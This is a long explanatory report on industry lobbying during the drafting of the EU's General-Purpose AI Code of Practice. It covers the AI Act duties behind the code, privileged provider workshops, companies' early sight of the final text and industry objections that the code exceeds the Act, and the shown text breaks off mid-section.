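# Lobbying and the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI: what critics alleged and what the final text shows

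## The code of practice, the law behind it and how its drafts were written

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that sets out how companies can comply with the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Gemini. These rules are in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, and the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, published it on 10 July 2025.

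Throughout the drafting, industry groups mostly complained that the text was too restrictive, while civil society groups and safety advocates thought the drafters deferred too much to technology companies, according to *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, a report by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The more serious charge is that companies had privileged access to the people writing the code and used it to weaken the text. Evidence of access, meaning the chance to put one's case to the drafters, is easily mistaken for evidence of influence, meaning a change in the text that would not have happened without the lobbying.

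### What the AI Act requires of providers

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. A company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market is a provider, and one that builds its own product on somebody else's model is a downstream provider.

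Article 53 applies to every provider. The current wording, which the European Commission's *Article 53* reproduces as it stood on 27 July 2026, contains four main duties:

- The provider must write technical documentation of the model, covering how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. It must hand this over on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models.
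- It must give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act.
- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, it has to identify and respect cases where a rightsholder (an author, publisher or other owner of copyright) has reserved the right to stop others mining a work for data.
- It must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, on a template that the AI Office supplies.

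Providers have to publish only the training summary. The documentation goes to authorities and business customers, and the authorities must keep what they receive confidential, including trade secrets. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the two documentation duties but not from the copyright policy or the training summary. The exemption does not apply if the model carries systemic risk.

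Systemic risk, in the Act, is a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. It can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets further duties for providers of such models. They must evaluate each model by standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

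Much depends on words like "adequate", "sufficiently detailed" and "state of the art", but the Act does not settle what they mean in practice. One reason is that general-purpose AI entered the bill late and the provisions on it remained relatively underspecified, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) recounts. When the European Parliament and the member states reached a deal on the Act in December 2023, they left much of the detail for later. The EU normally fills such gaps with harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. That procedure would have taken longer than the Act allowed, so the legislators added a code of practice.

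Article 56 governs the code. As reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56*, it says the AI Office is to "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. A code should address, among other things, the level of detail in the training summary, the type and nature of the systemic risks, and the measures for assessing and managing those risks, which must be proportionate.

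Article 56 allows the AI Office to invite all providers, the companies that the code will cover, and the national authorities "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code. Civil society organisations, industry, academia, downstream providers and independent experts "may support the process". But the next paragraph requires the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, to aim for a code that takes due account of the interests of all interested parties, including affected persons. A company can cite the wording about participation to defend its meetings with the drafters, and a campaign group can cite the wording about affected persons to object to them. The article does not specify how many meetings each group should get.

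The same article set a deadline of 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force. If no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found the code inadequate, the Commission could issue binding common rules instead.

### How the chairs wrote the drafts

On 30 July 2024, the AI Office invited interested parties to take part in drafting the code. Its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) said the process had to be "efficient and streamlined" because it had nine months to run. The AI Office also ran a public consultation alongside the call, which drew more than 430 responses.

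It then picked 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs (together, "the chairs") of four working groups. According to Lacourt, of the European Audiovisual Observatory, they were chosen for expertise, experience and independence, with consideration for geographical and gender balance. One group handled transparency and copyright. The other three covered how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how to reduce it through a company's internal governance. The third draft lists all 13 by name (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues), including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake.

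In each drafting round, the chairs published a draft, the working groups discussed it online, participants sent written comments, and a plenary of all participants heard a summary. The chairs also met providers in separate workshops and reported to the member states and a working group of the European Parliament. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a progress page from March 2025, sets out the calendar, and the announcements of the individual drafts give the other details.

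| Text | Published | Discussion and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Working groups 18–21 November, plenary 22 November, 354 written submissions |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Working groups 13–17 January 2025, written comments until 15 January, plenary 27 January |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Working groups from 17 March, plenary 28 March, written comments until 30 March |
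| Final text | 10 July 2025 | Adequacy assessment from 1 August |

The chairs built the first draft from the consultation responses and one workshop with providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. Providers had therefore spoken to the drafters as a group before any text existed. Comparing the published drafts cannot show what effect, if any, that meeting had.

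The timetable slipped twice. In December the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) scheduled the third draft for the week of 17 February, but it came three weeks late. The final text then appeared "more than two months after the original deadline", according to Agence Europe's *‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’ unveiled in extremis by European Commission*. Some delay was to be expected, since the chairs wrote in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that improving the text would take additional time for consultation and deliberation. The chairs published no version in the four months between the third draft and the final text, so outsiders can compare the two but cannot see when, or in what order, the wording changed.

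Published participation figures differ in what they count. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 people attended a single online meeting on 30 September 2024. The notices for the second and third drafts give a combined figure of around 1,000 stakeholders for the working groups and provider workshops, including government representatives and foreign observers. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), issued the day the code was published, reports input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The Commission's questions and answers on the final text give the highest figure, over 1,400, which covers everyone involved since the launch in July 2024. Another circulating figure, nearly 400, counts organisations, each of which could send several people.

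These figures all count people, so someone who logged in to one plenary counts as much as a company lawyer who commented on every draft and attended every workshop. The questions and answers also mention over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops across the three rounds. Those numbers are a better guide to how much work went in, but they don't show whose comments the chairs adopted.

Independent experts wrote the code, but officials at the AI Office also helped shape it and were involved at every stage. The Office appointed the chairs, ran the meetings and, in parallel with the code, wrote the template for the training summary itself. It also helped judge whether the code was good enough, and it now enforces the law.

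### The three chapters, and what a signature is worth

The final text has three chapters. The transparency chapter is for all providers and centres on a Model Documentation Form, a single document for recording the information that Article 53 requires a company to give authorities and downstream providers. The copyright chapter is also for all providers and sets out what the compulsory copyright policy should contain, including a contact point and a complaints procedure for rightsholders.

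The safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. These providers adopt a framework for assessing and mitigating that risk. Jones Day's *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that, before putting a model on the market, they must also write a Model Report describing how they have assessed and mitigated the risk, and then keep it up to date. The chapter also covers evaluation, incident reporting and protection against model theft.

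The third draft had 18 commitments, two on transparency and copyright and 16 on safety and security, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Commitments are the headline promises under which the detailed measures sit. The final text has twelve commitments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025). Readers need to compare the measures to see how much of the code was cut, because drafters can merge two commitments without dropping a duty, or remove a commitment's substance while keeping its heading.

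Before companies could rely on the code, the Commission and the member states had to decide whether it was good enough to show compliance, a step called the adequacy assessment. On 1 August 2025, one day before the rules for general-purpose models began to apply, the Commission gave its opinion that the code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55 (CADE, *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, 2025). The AI Board reached the same view in a separate assessment. The test in Article 56 is whether a code covers the legal duties. A code could pass it and still be weaker than an earlier draft that would also have passed, so the adequacy assessment does not refute the critics' claims.

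Originally, the AI Office and the Board were to assess codes together. Under the 2026 amending law, the Commission decides, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board" (Council of the EU, 2026). The old paragraph also let the Commission approve a code by a formal act and give it general validity across the EU, but the replacement paragraph does not.

A company that signs the code mostly gains a simpler relationship with the Commission, which enforces the rules. For a signatory, meaning a provider that has signed the code or one or more of its chapters, the Commission concentrates on checking whether the company keeps to the code. A provider that does not sign must show compliance by other adequate means. In its guidance on signing, the European Commission (2025) suggests a gap analysis that compares the provider's own measures with those in the code, and says that companies that do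 not sign can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. A provider can sign or withdraw at any time. It may also sign only some chapters, as xAI did with the one on safety and security, but it then loses the benefit of signing for the duties covered by the chapters it leaves out.

The AI Office promised that, until August 2026, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. According to the Commission's questions and answers, the AI Office "will not consider" such companies to have broken their commitments, but the guidance on signing uses the slightly weaker "will not necessarily". Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines, including against signatories. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

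Signing the code does not give a company legal immunity. Under Article 53, only companies that follow a harmonised standard receive a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities initially assume they comply. Following the code only helps a company "demonstrate compliance" until such a standard exists. The law firm Crowell & Moring concludes in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* that adherence is not conclusive evidence that a company has obeyed the law. The Commission advertises "more legal certainty" for signatories. Both can be right, because the code can offer more certainty than the other routes open to a provider without offering complete certainty.

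Because the code is voluntary, it is of little use to the AI Office if no major provider signs it. The drafters therefore had a reason to consider what providers would accept, whether or not any provider had lobbied them.

### Three tests for influence

AI policy researchers often discuss lobbying under the term "regulatory capture". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes its definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, for whom capture is the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. This definition is broad enough to include a children's charity that gets a clause into a law, whereas the word usually implies that an agency has come to serve the industry it oversees. The paper is more helpful on why AI is prone to capture. The technology changes fast, companies know far more about it than officials do, and resources are concentrated in a few firms. Officials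 who recognise the limits of their knowledge therefore turn for advice to the firms with the most at stake. This account fits the making of the code fairly well, but it only describes a risk, and the paper uses it to warn against hasty regulation, a warning the code's critics are unlikely to share.

Political science has better tools for finding evidence in a particular case. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) reviewed how researchers had tried to measure what lobbyists achieve and found three methods.

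One way to measure lobbying influence is to ask people who was influential. The answers are easy to collect but unreliable. Lobbyists exaggerate their success to please their members, or play it down to avoid rousing opponents. Dür reports that on EU trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complained of the other's power. Statements about the code need the same caution. When the final text came out, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, said, "Model providers obtained important concessions." Benifei was well placed to know, but he was arguing that companies now had no excuse for not keeping to the code, and in that remark he did not identify the concessions or explain how the companies got them.

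Another method, process-tracing, follows a decision step by step, looking at what a group wanted, whom it met, how officials reacted and what the outcome was. Done well, it can rule out competing explanations. But the record usually has gaps, especially where meetings were private, and a researcher may wrongly conclude from the missing evidence that a group had no influence. Dür concludes that the method tends to underestimate influence.

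The remaining method, preference attainment, ignores the process and compares the outcome with what each group asked for. In a study of 15 legislative proposals, Schneider and Baltz measured how far national governments moved towards the positions of interest groups. Applied to a draft and a final text, their calculation looks like this:

movement = |g − d| − |g − f|

Here g is the position the group asked for, d the position in the draft and f the position in the final text. A positive result means the text moved towards the group. The method detects even secret lobbying, because influence by any route should show up in the outcome. But it also counts coincidental movement as influence, so it tends to overestimate. Dür advises combining methods that err in opposite directions.

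For the code, that advice means asking three questions about each disputed change. Did the group have access to the drafters? Did the text move towards what the group asked for? Is there another good explanation for the change, such as a legal constraint, a technical objection, pressure from a foreign government, or the same request from people with opposite interests? The case for influence is strong only if the first two answers are yes and the third is no.

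The tests can miss some influence. A group may have blocked someone else's demand for a stricter rule, which would leave the text unchanged. Lobbying over the Act itself, before December 2023, may have narrowed what any code could require, and comparing the code's drafts would not show this. Drafters may also soften a rule in advance because they expect companies to refuse it. That is a kind of power, but if nobody lobbied, it is not influence as defined here.

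General experience of EU lobbying does not settle what to expect either. *Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) drew on the positions of more than a thousand non-state actors and argued that business is on the whole less successful than citizen groups in EU law-making. It found that business can protect its interests when there is little conflict between groups or when the European Parliament's role is restricted. There was plenty of conflict over the code, so the first condition does not favour the companies. The second does, because the chairs briefed Parliament but it had no vote on the text. The study also concerned legislation, and the code is not legislation.

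An invented case shows why access and movement are not enough to show that lobbying changed a rule. A draft requires providers to keep their test records for ten years. A trade association wants five, and meets the drafters in April. In July the final text sets the period at five years. The association had access, and by the formula the text moved five years in its direction, the whole distance. But if a government lawyer had written to the drafters in February to point out that another EU law forbids keeping some of these records for more than five years, they would have made the change anyway. If instead there was no letter, the minutes show the drafters defending ten years until the association produced its cost estimates, and a sentence from its paper appears in the July text, then the association very probably did change the rule, although the access and the movement are the same.

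## Access to the drafters: company workshops and early sight of the final text

Companies that develop general-purpose AI models met the chairs in workshops that other participants could not attend. The Commission announced these workshops, so nobody disputes that they took place. In June 2025 the press reported that the same companies had also seen a late version of the code before everyone else. The evidence for this is good, but it supports a narrower claim than some critics made.

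### The April 2025 investigation

The fullest outside account of the workshops is *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published on 30 April 2025, ten weeks before the final text. Corporate Europe Observatory is a research and campaign group that opposes corporate influence on EU policy. LobbyControl is a registered association in Cologne that campaigns for transparency in politics. Two non-profit funders, the Schöpflin foundation and Olin, supported LobbyControl in 2024, according to the imprint of its EU lobbying report, *Brüssel im Fadenkreuz von Machtinteressen* (Katzemich, Eschmann and Eberhardt, 2024).

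The two groups interviewed insiders and analysed lobbying papers. They quote five people by name from organisations that followed the drafting: Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain, Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19, Nicole Pfister Fetz and Nina George of the European Writers' Council, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. None of the five spoke for a provider, the AI Office or the chairs. Other interviewees stayed anonymous, including someone at an AI governance non-profit who wanted to speak freely. For several statements about how the meetings ran, the groups cite only "sources".

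The lobbying papers from Google, Microsoft and others show what companies wanted from the text, including a demand on discrimination that Google and Microsoft worded identically. They show little about who got to speak to the chairs. The investigation's claims about access rest on its interviews and on what the Commission had already made public. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) confirms that Pfister Fetz and George gave interviews, and it endorses the criticism. The quotations are therefore very likely genuine, but this is not independent corroboration because it comes from the interviewees' own organisation.

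The groups asked the Commission and the AI Office for comment but had received no reply when they published. They also alleged that consultants working for the AI Office had business ties to model providers.

### Workshops for providers only

The AI Office held the first provider workshop on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice drafting* (2024), providers were the main addressees of the code under Article 56 and should therefore be able to discuss it "directly with the Chairs and Vice-Chairs" in all four drafting rounds. These workshops were in addition to the working groups, which providers could attend like other participants.

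The chairs led the discussion with guiding questions, which could draw on the providers' written responses to the public consultation. The Chatham House rule applied, so participants could use what they heard but not reveal who said it. The agenda covered the whole code, with one part on systemic risk and the other on transparency and copyright. The European Commission's March 2025 calendar lists more provider workshops in the week of 20 January and a fourth round in the week of 24 March.

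When the investigation appeared, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring". He told Euronews that all participants "had the same opportunity to engage in the process through the ..." (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). Taken literally, the claim about channels is wrong. The Commission's own calendar page describes the workshops as something providers had "in addition to their Plenary participation", and civil society groups had nothing equivalent until the drafting was nearly over. Regnier may have meant that the working groups and written comments were open to everyone on equal terms. That would be easier to defend, but it leaves out the workshops, which the critics were complaining about.

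*Regulating AI Agents* points out that Article 56 of the AI Act gives providers the leading role. That is a good reason for giving them an extra channel, and it weakens the charge of favouritism. Farrell told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise in which the AI Office included civil society, which the Act did not require, and gave the providers direct access.

Before drafting began, the industry had also made a practical case for involving providers. Padova and Thess (2024), in *The AIA Code of Practice*, a paper for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade body, called it critical to ensure "broad and effective participation" by providers. They argued that because the code is voluntary, both its content and the drafting process had to be attractive. IAPP's *Report offers drafting recommendations for EU's general-purpose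 AI code of practice* quotes their warning that providers might otherwise stay out and rely on in-house compliance.

Providers know things about their models that outsiders cannot easily find out, such as how long a test takes or how much a safeguard degrades the product, and drafters who never consult them may write rules that nobody can follow. This is one good reason to hold workshops on model evaluation, but it is a weaker reason to hold private workshops on copyright, because rightsholders also have practical knowledge, for instance about whether companies respect their opt-outs.

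The argument that the procedure must please the companies is about their bargaining power. A civil society representative told the investigators anonymously that the code would be "a joke" if the companies refused to sign, so the drafters would give them "enough to get them to sign". A company can threaten refusal more effectively if it can tell the drafters in person what it objects to in each clause.

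Neither argument is a reason to deny other participants a proper record of the discussions. The Commission had promised that the AI Office would draw up high-level minutes of the workshops and make them available to all plenary participants. According to unnamed sources in the investigation, the AI Office never distributed them.

In February 2026 the Commission said that it held minutes of five workshops, a list of participating organisations and a list of all participants, among other documents, according to the researcher Mateus Carvalho's correspondence on AsktheEU, a website for requesting EU documents. The correspondence does not identify the workshops or show who had received the minutes during the drafting. The Commission had promised the minutes to participants, not to the public, so an outsider's having to request them does not prove that it broke its promise. The allegation therefore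 still rests on the unnamed sources. Publishing such records was evidently practicable, since the Commission put the working groups' minutes and a participant list online for a later code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, as the European Commission's *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* shows.

### How many companies, and from where

Fifteen of the organisations invited to the provider workshops were US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. They made up nearly half of the total, which implies that a little over 30 organisations were invited. The European companies included Mistral AI of France and Silo AI of Finland.

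Corporate Europe Observatory calls this the "reported" list, so the figure appears to come from earlier reporting. An invitation also does not prove attendance. In the version that Euronews quoted, the workshops simply "included" the 15 companies. The American share is in any case weak evidence of favour, because the AI Office invited companies as providers, and many of the largest providers are American.

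Google complained of the opposite imbalance. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, it said that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". By headcount this was correct, since some 30 providers made up fewer than one in ten of the nearly 400 organisations that the AI Office had approved. But the two groups say that only a superficial reading could support Google's complaint, and on access to the chairs they are right. A company in a workshop for 30 organisations has a far better chance of a real exchange with the chairs than a charity in an online meeting for hundreds. Google's private meeting with the Commission was also a form of access.

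### Meetings for everyone else

The other 350 or so organisations could join working groups and plenaries and comment in writing. According to the investigation, participants in the online meetings submitted questions in advance through Slido, an audience polling platform, and voted for the ones they wanted answered. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Van der Geest said there was no chat, only emojis to applaud or disapprove of a speaker. Participants could not unmute themselves, but they could apply beforehand for a speaking slot. The European Commission said participants in these meetings "can express comments", which is consistent with the investigation's account only if Slido questions and booked speaking slots count as comments.

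Van der Geest spoke on the record about the restrictions. The more damaging allegation, that officials sometimes side-stepped controversial questions, comes from unnamed sources, and the investigators give no example. Some filtering was unavoidable with so many people online. Ranking questions by votes favours whoever can organise the most votes, which is not necessarily companies.

For that reason, it mattered that participants did not know who else was taking part. Pfister Fetz asked for a full list of individual participants and did not get one, so she wrote down every name she saw on the screen and looked people up afterwards to find potential allies. The Commission did link to a list of participating organisations from its calendar page, but participants could not tell from it whom to contact.

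The official deadlines for comments were short. The comment period for the second draft included Christmas and New Year, and the period for the third lasted 19 days, according to the dates in LexisNexis' *Commission experts publish third draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). According to the investigation, the deadline to apply for a speaking slot could fall before participants had received the document under discussion. The European Writers' Council complained privately to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, about a "rushed procedure".

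Companies had the same deadlines for written comments as civil society groups, but more staff to meet them. Many of those groups relied on one or two people to follow the entire process. The anonymous source at the AI governance non-profit said Big Tech firms had more policy staff than all the civil society organisations combined. That may well be true, but the investigation gives no staff numbers.

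Responses fell by roughly 30 per cent between the second and third drafts. According to the approximate figures in Carvalho's correspondence, responses to the general feedback form dropped from 229 to 158, and those to the form for the working group on assessing systemic risk dropped from 150 to 107. Small organisations may have been running out of time, or some participants may have already made their point, but the totals do not show who dropped out.

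The investigators overstate at least one complaint. They write that the third draft came nearly a month late "without communication from the AI Office". But Agence Europe's *Publication of third version of European AI Code of Practice postponed* (2025) reports that the Commission announced the delay on its website on 21 February, at the end of the week in which the draft was due. Participants may still not have received a direct message.

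The complaint about the civil society workshop is stronger. Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop like the ones the providers had, but got only one, after the third draft. Van der Geest said that the organisers told them "there would only be minor changes possible". A named participant vouches for this, and the Commission's March calendar, which lists the provider workshops week by week, lists none for civil society. The chairs went on to make changes that several members of the European Parliament called significant, so if van der Geest's account is accurate, the organisers told civil society that the text was nearly settled when it was not.

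### Why one group left and others stayed

Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the process on 2 April 2025. Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations* attributes the withdrawal to the absence of safeguards for the right to information and to the technology industry's "overwhelming influence in the process". Eunews' *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (2025) gives the second reason, in translation, as the "exorbitant weight of industry".

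Only one of these reasons concerns access, while the other concerns what the draft left out. Reporters Without Borders had pressed the drafters about deepfakes, propaganda and false information generated by language models, and accused them of disregarding these risks. The organisation left three days after the last round of written comments had closed, when it had little formal opportunity left to influence the draft. Its departure shows how strongly it objected, but adds no evidence about what companies said or obtained in their meetings.

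A few days earlier, news publishers had voiced similar doubts without walking out. News Media Europe's *Statement of concern regarding draft AI code of practice* (2025) questioned the "quality, independence and fairness" of the consultation but still described the publishers as participants. They suspected that the draft served a political agenda to make Europe more competitive by weakening intellectual property rules.

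A civil society representative who asked for anonymity told the investigators that staying let the organisers "rubber stamp" the process, but leaving risked that "the bare minimums are lowered if we're not there". This is hard to reconcile with the investigation's description of the process as "Potemkin participation", meaning participation for show, because a group that expects the text to get worse in its absence must think its presence has some effect. Most of the evidence suggests that civil society had real but inferior access. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by the human rights organisation WITNESS, similarly acknowledged progress in the final text but objected to the "closed-doors process conducted with industry".

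### Who saw the final text first

After the third draft, the chairs worked on the final version in private while the Commission tried to win companies' support. In a June update, *EU AI Act's Code of Practice and summary of training content*, the publishers' association STM reported that the AI Office had "engaged bilaterally with model providers to secure support".

On 24 June the regulatory news service MLex reported that AI companies had received a revised draft. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see revised EU code of practice*, reported that the draft streamlined the measures on systemic risk, clarified the principle of proportionality, and widened the categories of risk to include fundamental rights and democratic processes. It kept outside evaluators but set conditions under which companies could use internal teams. These details are too specific to be a rumour, and Bertuzzi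 had probably seen the draft or spoken to somebody who had.

The draft Bertuzzi described dealt with systemic risk. STM complained in its update that the AI Office had not yet disclosed key elements, especially on copyright, and said these might affect whether companies signed. Together, the two accounts suggest that by late June the companies had the safety and security measures but perhaps not the copyright chapter.

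They were due to see the rest soon afterwards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the companies invited to a meeting on 2 July to see the final version, according to *AI model providers invited to key meeting on EU code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Euronews had an internal document about what seems to be the same meeting, and *EU Commission to stage workshop in effort to push companies to sign* (Kroet, 2025) quotes one of the topics as the "benefits of signing the Code". A timeline by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) also lists a provider workshop around then, along with a joint closing event.

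The accusation that drew most on these events came on 30 June, when Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a small set of leading US companies had enjoyed bilateral meetings and "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". Paul Nemitz had retired that year from a senior post at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati works on AI governance at The Future Society, a non-profit. Nemitz may have had inside knowledge, but the article cites no source for the claim and appeared six days after Bertuzzi's first report, so it should not count as separate confirmation. The claim also goes further than Bertuzzi, who wrote of companies developing general-purpose models and did not say that only American ones had the draft.

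Nemitz and Oueslati are more persuasive on why early access was risky. They argued that some in the EU had come to measure the code's success by whether Big Tech signed it, which let companies dilute the text by threatening not to sign. The meeting of 2 July fits that description, since its declared purpose was to discuss the benefits of signing. The Commission also had an obvious administrative reason to hold it, since it wanted to know before August which companies intended to sign, but the access was still unequal.

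Everyone else had to wait until 3 July, when the AI Office held an online closing plenary. Nearly a thousand people attended, but the texts were still unpublished, as Szczepanski (2025) reported the next day in *AI Act*. Participants received only a presentation of the key changes. In a joint letter dated 4 July, which the European Writers' Council's *Code of Practice* (2025) reproduces, signatories including The Future Society and Pour Demain thanked the Commission and the chairs for the presentation but objected to the deletion of provisions on public transparency. They asked the drafters to go back to the second or third draft on this point. They had seen only a summary of the changes, so they could not propose amendments to the new wording.

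The members of the European Parliament who followed the code were also unhappy. Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 9 July, in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*, that a cross-party group had sent written questions to the Commission. The group included Brando Benifei, Michael McNamara, Axel Voss, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak. They asked how the Commission had safeguarded due process if it had not consulted Parliament on significant late changes "while most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft", as quoted by IAPP.

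The letter mixes first-hand and second-hand evidence. The members knew whether anyone had consulted them, and Benifei and McNamara co-chaired Parliament's working group on the Act. But the members used "reportedly" in their claim about the providers, so they were relying on someone else's account. The phrases "most providers" and "the full text" also go beyond what Bertuzzi had described in June. The claim may refer to the meeting of 2 July, but seeing a text at a meeting is different from receiving a copy, which a company's lawyers can do much more with.

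Other participants received the text on 10 July, when the AI Office published the code and sent them links in a thank-you message, which CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reproduces. Virkkunen called the code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". The European Commission press release lists rightsholders, academics and civil society organisations among the contributors, so her words are not necessarily the admission of industry influence that a critic might see in them. Benifei and McNamara softened their tone after publication. According to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*, they said that lobbying and geopolitics had shaped the drafting but that the result still balanced industry concerns and civil society demands.

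Providers almost certainly saw a late draft before other participants did. Regnier's denial dates from April, so it does not cover this. It is much less clear what the companies did with their early access. The text was still changing at the end. On the day of publication, Bertuzzi (2025) noted in *AI developers see final iteration of EU code of practice* that the last version included some final changes, with mixed results on copyright, but did not say who had asked for them. A company that had the draft by 24 June had at least 16 days to object to specific wording, while other participants had seven days after the closing plenary and no draft text to work from.

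Providers that signed the code now meet regularly with the AI Office in the Signatory Taskforce. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, they discussed how to carry out specific measures in the safety and copyright chapters, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

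## The industry objection that the code is too burdensome

Industry bodies objected to both the drafts and the final text of the code. They mainly complained that the chairs had used a voluntary document to add duties that the AI Act does not contain. They were right about several measures, but some of the wording they wanted deleted comes almost directly from the Act.

### Who objected

Around the end of March 2025, technology associations from across Europe published an open letter, *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025). The signatories included Bitkom of Germany, Numeum of France, NLdigital of the Netherlands and start-up bodies such as Allied for Startups. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* counted 12 associations, but the copy on the Czech Confederation of Industry's website lists 15. The signatories called the third draft encouraging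 "but still insufficient" and complained of heavy reporting duties, but they named few specific measures. A paper dated 1 April is more useful because in it eight associations from Central and Eastern Europe went through the draft point by point.

In May, ten organisations issued a joint statement, *Putting Simplification into Action*. They included CCIA Europe, which represents Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, among others; DOT Europe, a lobby group for internet companies; and business federations from Denmark and Sweden. The organisations wanted the final text to be "significantly simpler, less prescriptive and in line with the AI Act", and warned that companies might otherwise not sign the code.

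Companies were more specific in papers they sent to the German government, which are published in Germany's lobby register. Google Germany's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025), a register entry, lists six papers. One is *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a two-page paper that Google sent to the finance ministry on 17 February. Another is the confidential *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, in which several unnamed providers set out their shared objections. Both papers concern the second draft, and the third draft no longer contained some of what the companies had objected to.

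The register also contains an unsigned paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. Its file number includes the date 8 April 2025, the same date as Microsoft Deutschland's register entry, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025). Microsoft may therefore have filed the paper, but the matching dates don't prove it.

### Whether the code went beyond the Act

eco's *Positionpaper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) states the legal argument best. eco, an association of about 1,000 internet companies, argued that the Act is already a "democratically agreed balance" of interests, so anyone who wants to add to it should go through the legislature. In its summary, Google similarly accused the drafters of bringing back ideas that legislators had debated and rejected. The argument is serious because the chairs had no mandate to make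 law, and because companies that do not sign face extra scrutiny, which makes the code less voluntary in practice than on paper.

According to the official description, quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the code helps providers meet existing duties "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". Testing this claim requires comparing each measure with the Act. A measure's absence from the Act doesn't by itself disprove the claim, because the code was meant to give content to the Act's vaguer terms. A fairer test is whether the measure explains a duty in the Act or removes a choice that the Act leaves to the provider.

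Some of the objections fail this test. The third draft required providers to give downstream providers "additional information necessary" to understand a model's capabilities and limitations. The Central and Eastern European associations complained that this was "not rooted in the AI Act". But the chairs had copied the duty almost word for word from Article 53, which requires providers to give downstream providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and treats the Act's list of items as a minimum.

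The same associations saw no legal basis for testing a model as part of a larger product. The third draft required evaluations to "take into account reasonably foreseeable integrations of the model into an AI system". But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's use, among others. People mostly use models through products, so an assessment that ignored products would miss many of those risks.

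The associations also dismissed loss of control, meaning that people could no longer direct or stop an AI model, as a largely theoretical risk. But recital 110 of the Act names "unintended issues of control" among the risks that need attention. Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, guide its interpretation but create no duties. The associations wrote that the draft, "like the AI Act", had no basis in scientific practice, so on this point they were also disagreeing with the Act itself.

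Industry had a better case against four other measures in the third draft:

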